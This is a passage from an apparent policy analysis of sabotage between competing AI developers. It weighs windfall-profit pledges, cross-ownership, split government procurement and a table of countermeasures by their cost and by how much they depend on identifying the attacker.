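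Bova and colleagues examined whether developers would pledge to donate their windfall profits. In a typical case with two developers, both do better by pledging all of their windfall if they value the donations at least 60% as much as keeping the money, because the added precautions make up for the lost profits. The pledge could take effect only if everyone signed, which would prevent some developers from benefiting without joining but would also let a single refusal block it.

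The model treats each developer's ability as fixed, so it cannot show how much effort a smaller prize would discourage. With the simple cost curves used earlier, halving the prize spread halves both effort and sabotage. A clause that applied only to extreme profits would preserve most ordinary rewards but do little to deter sabotage aimed at smaller prizes.

Enforcement is the other weakness. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company rich enough to owe the donation might also be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They find that even after learning who is ahead, developers usually prefer the clause to having none, although the leader would like to weaken it. That is weak evidence of what the winner would do once the race was over and the money was due. The winner could also spend its earnings on new data centers and report little profit. A tax would be harder to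 avoid than a promise, but a country that taxed its winner heavily might worry about helping foreign rivals.

Developers could instead share gains by owning parts of each other. If two rivals each owned 10% of the other, a tenth of the winner's value would go to the loser, and the gap between their payoffs would fall from $100 billion to $80 billion. This arrangement would not depend on the winner keeping a promise. But companies that own parts of each other have less reason to cut prices or build better products, so antitrust authorities might object.

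Large customers could narrow the gap between the rewards for first and second place without any agreement between developers. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several companies so that one can check another's work. Dividing contracts this way would also increase the reward for second place. However, some users may get a slightly worse model, and managing several suppliers takes more work.

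### Cost and dependence on attribution

The measures differ most in how much they depend on knowing who caused the harm:

| Measure | Main cost | Need to identify the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Backups and spare capacity | Storage, machines and staff | None |
| Access limits and change records | Slower engineering work | None to limit damage, though the records help identify insiders |
| Sharing attack data | Legal risk and exposure of weaknesses | None to improve defenses |
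| Audits of suppliers | Access for auditors and disputes over fair comparisons | Low, because the customer knows its supplier |
| Notice of restricted answers | Copiers learn when to switch accounts | Low, because the provider made the change |
| Whistleblower protection and rewards | False reports and payments | None beforehand, since the report may name the attacker |
| Fines, damages and prison | Long investigations and trials | High |
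| Trade restrictions and sanctions | Retaliation and mistakes | High, but with a lower standard of proof |
| Windfall clause or shared ownership | Less effort or weaker competition | None |

Backups and change records are the easiest to justify, because a developer can adopt them alone and they are useful even if no competitor attacks. Supplier audits and notices need rules that bind everyone, since a provider gains little by exposing only itself, but they are still cheaper than trying to prove a secret motive in court. Larger fines are easy to write into law, but where attackers are rarely identified, spending on evidence would deter more sabotage. A windfall clause doesn't require evidence of sabotage, but it requires the most from developers, because the likely winner has to give up part of the prize.
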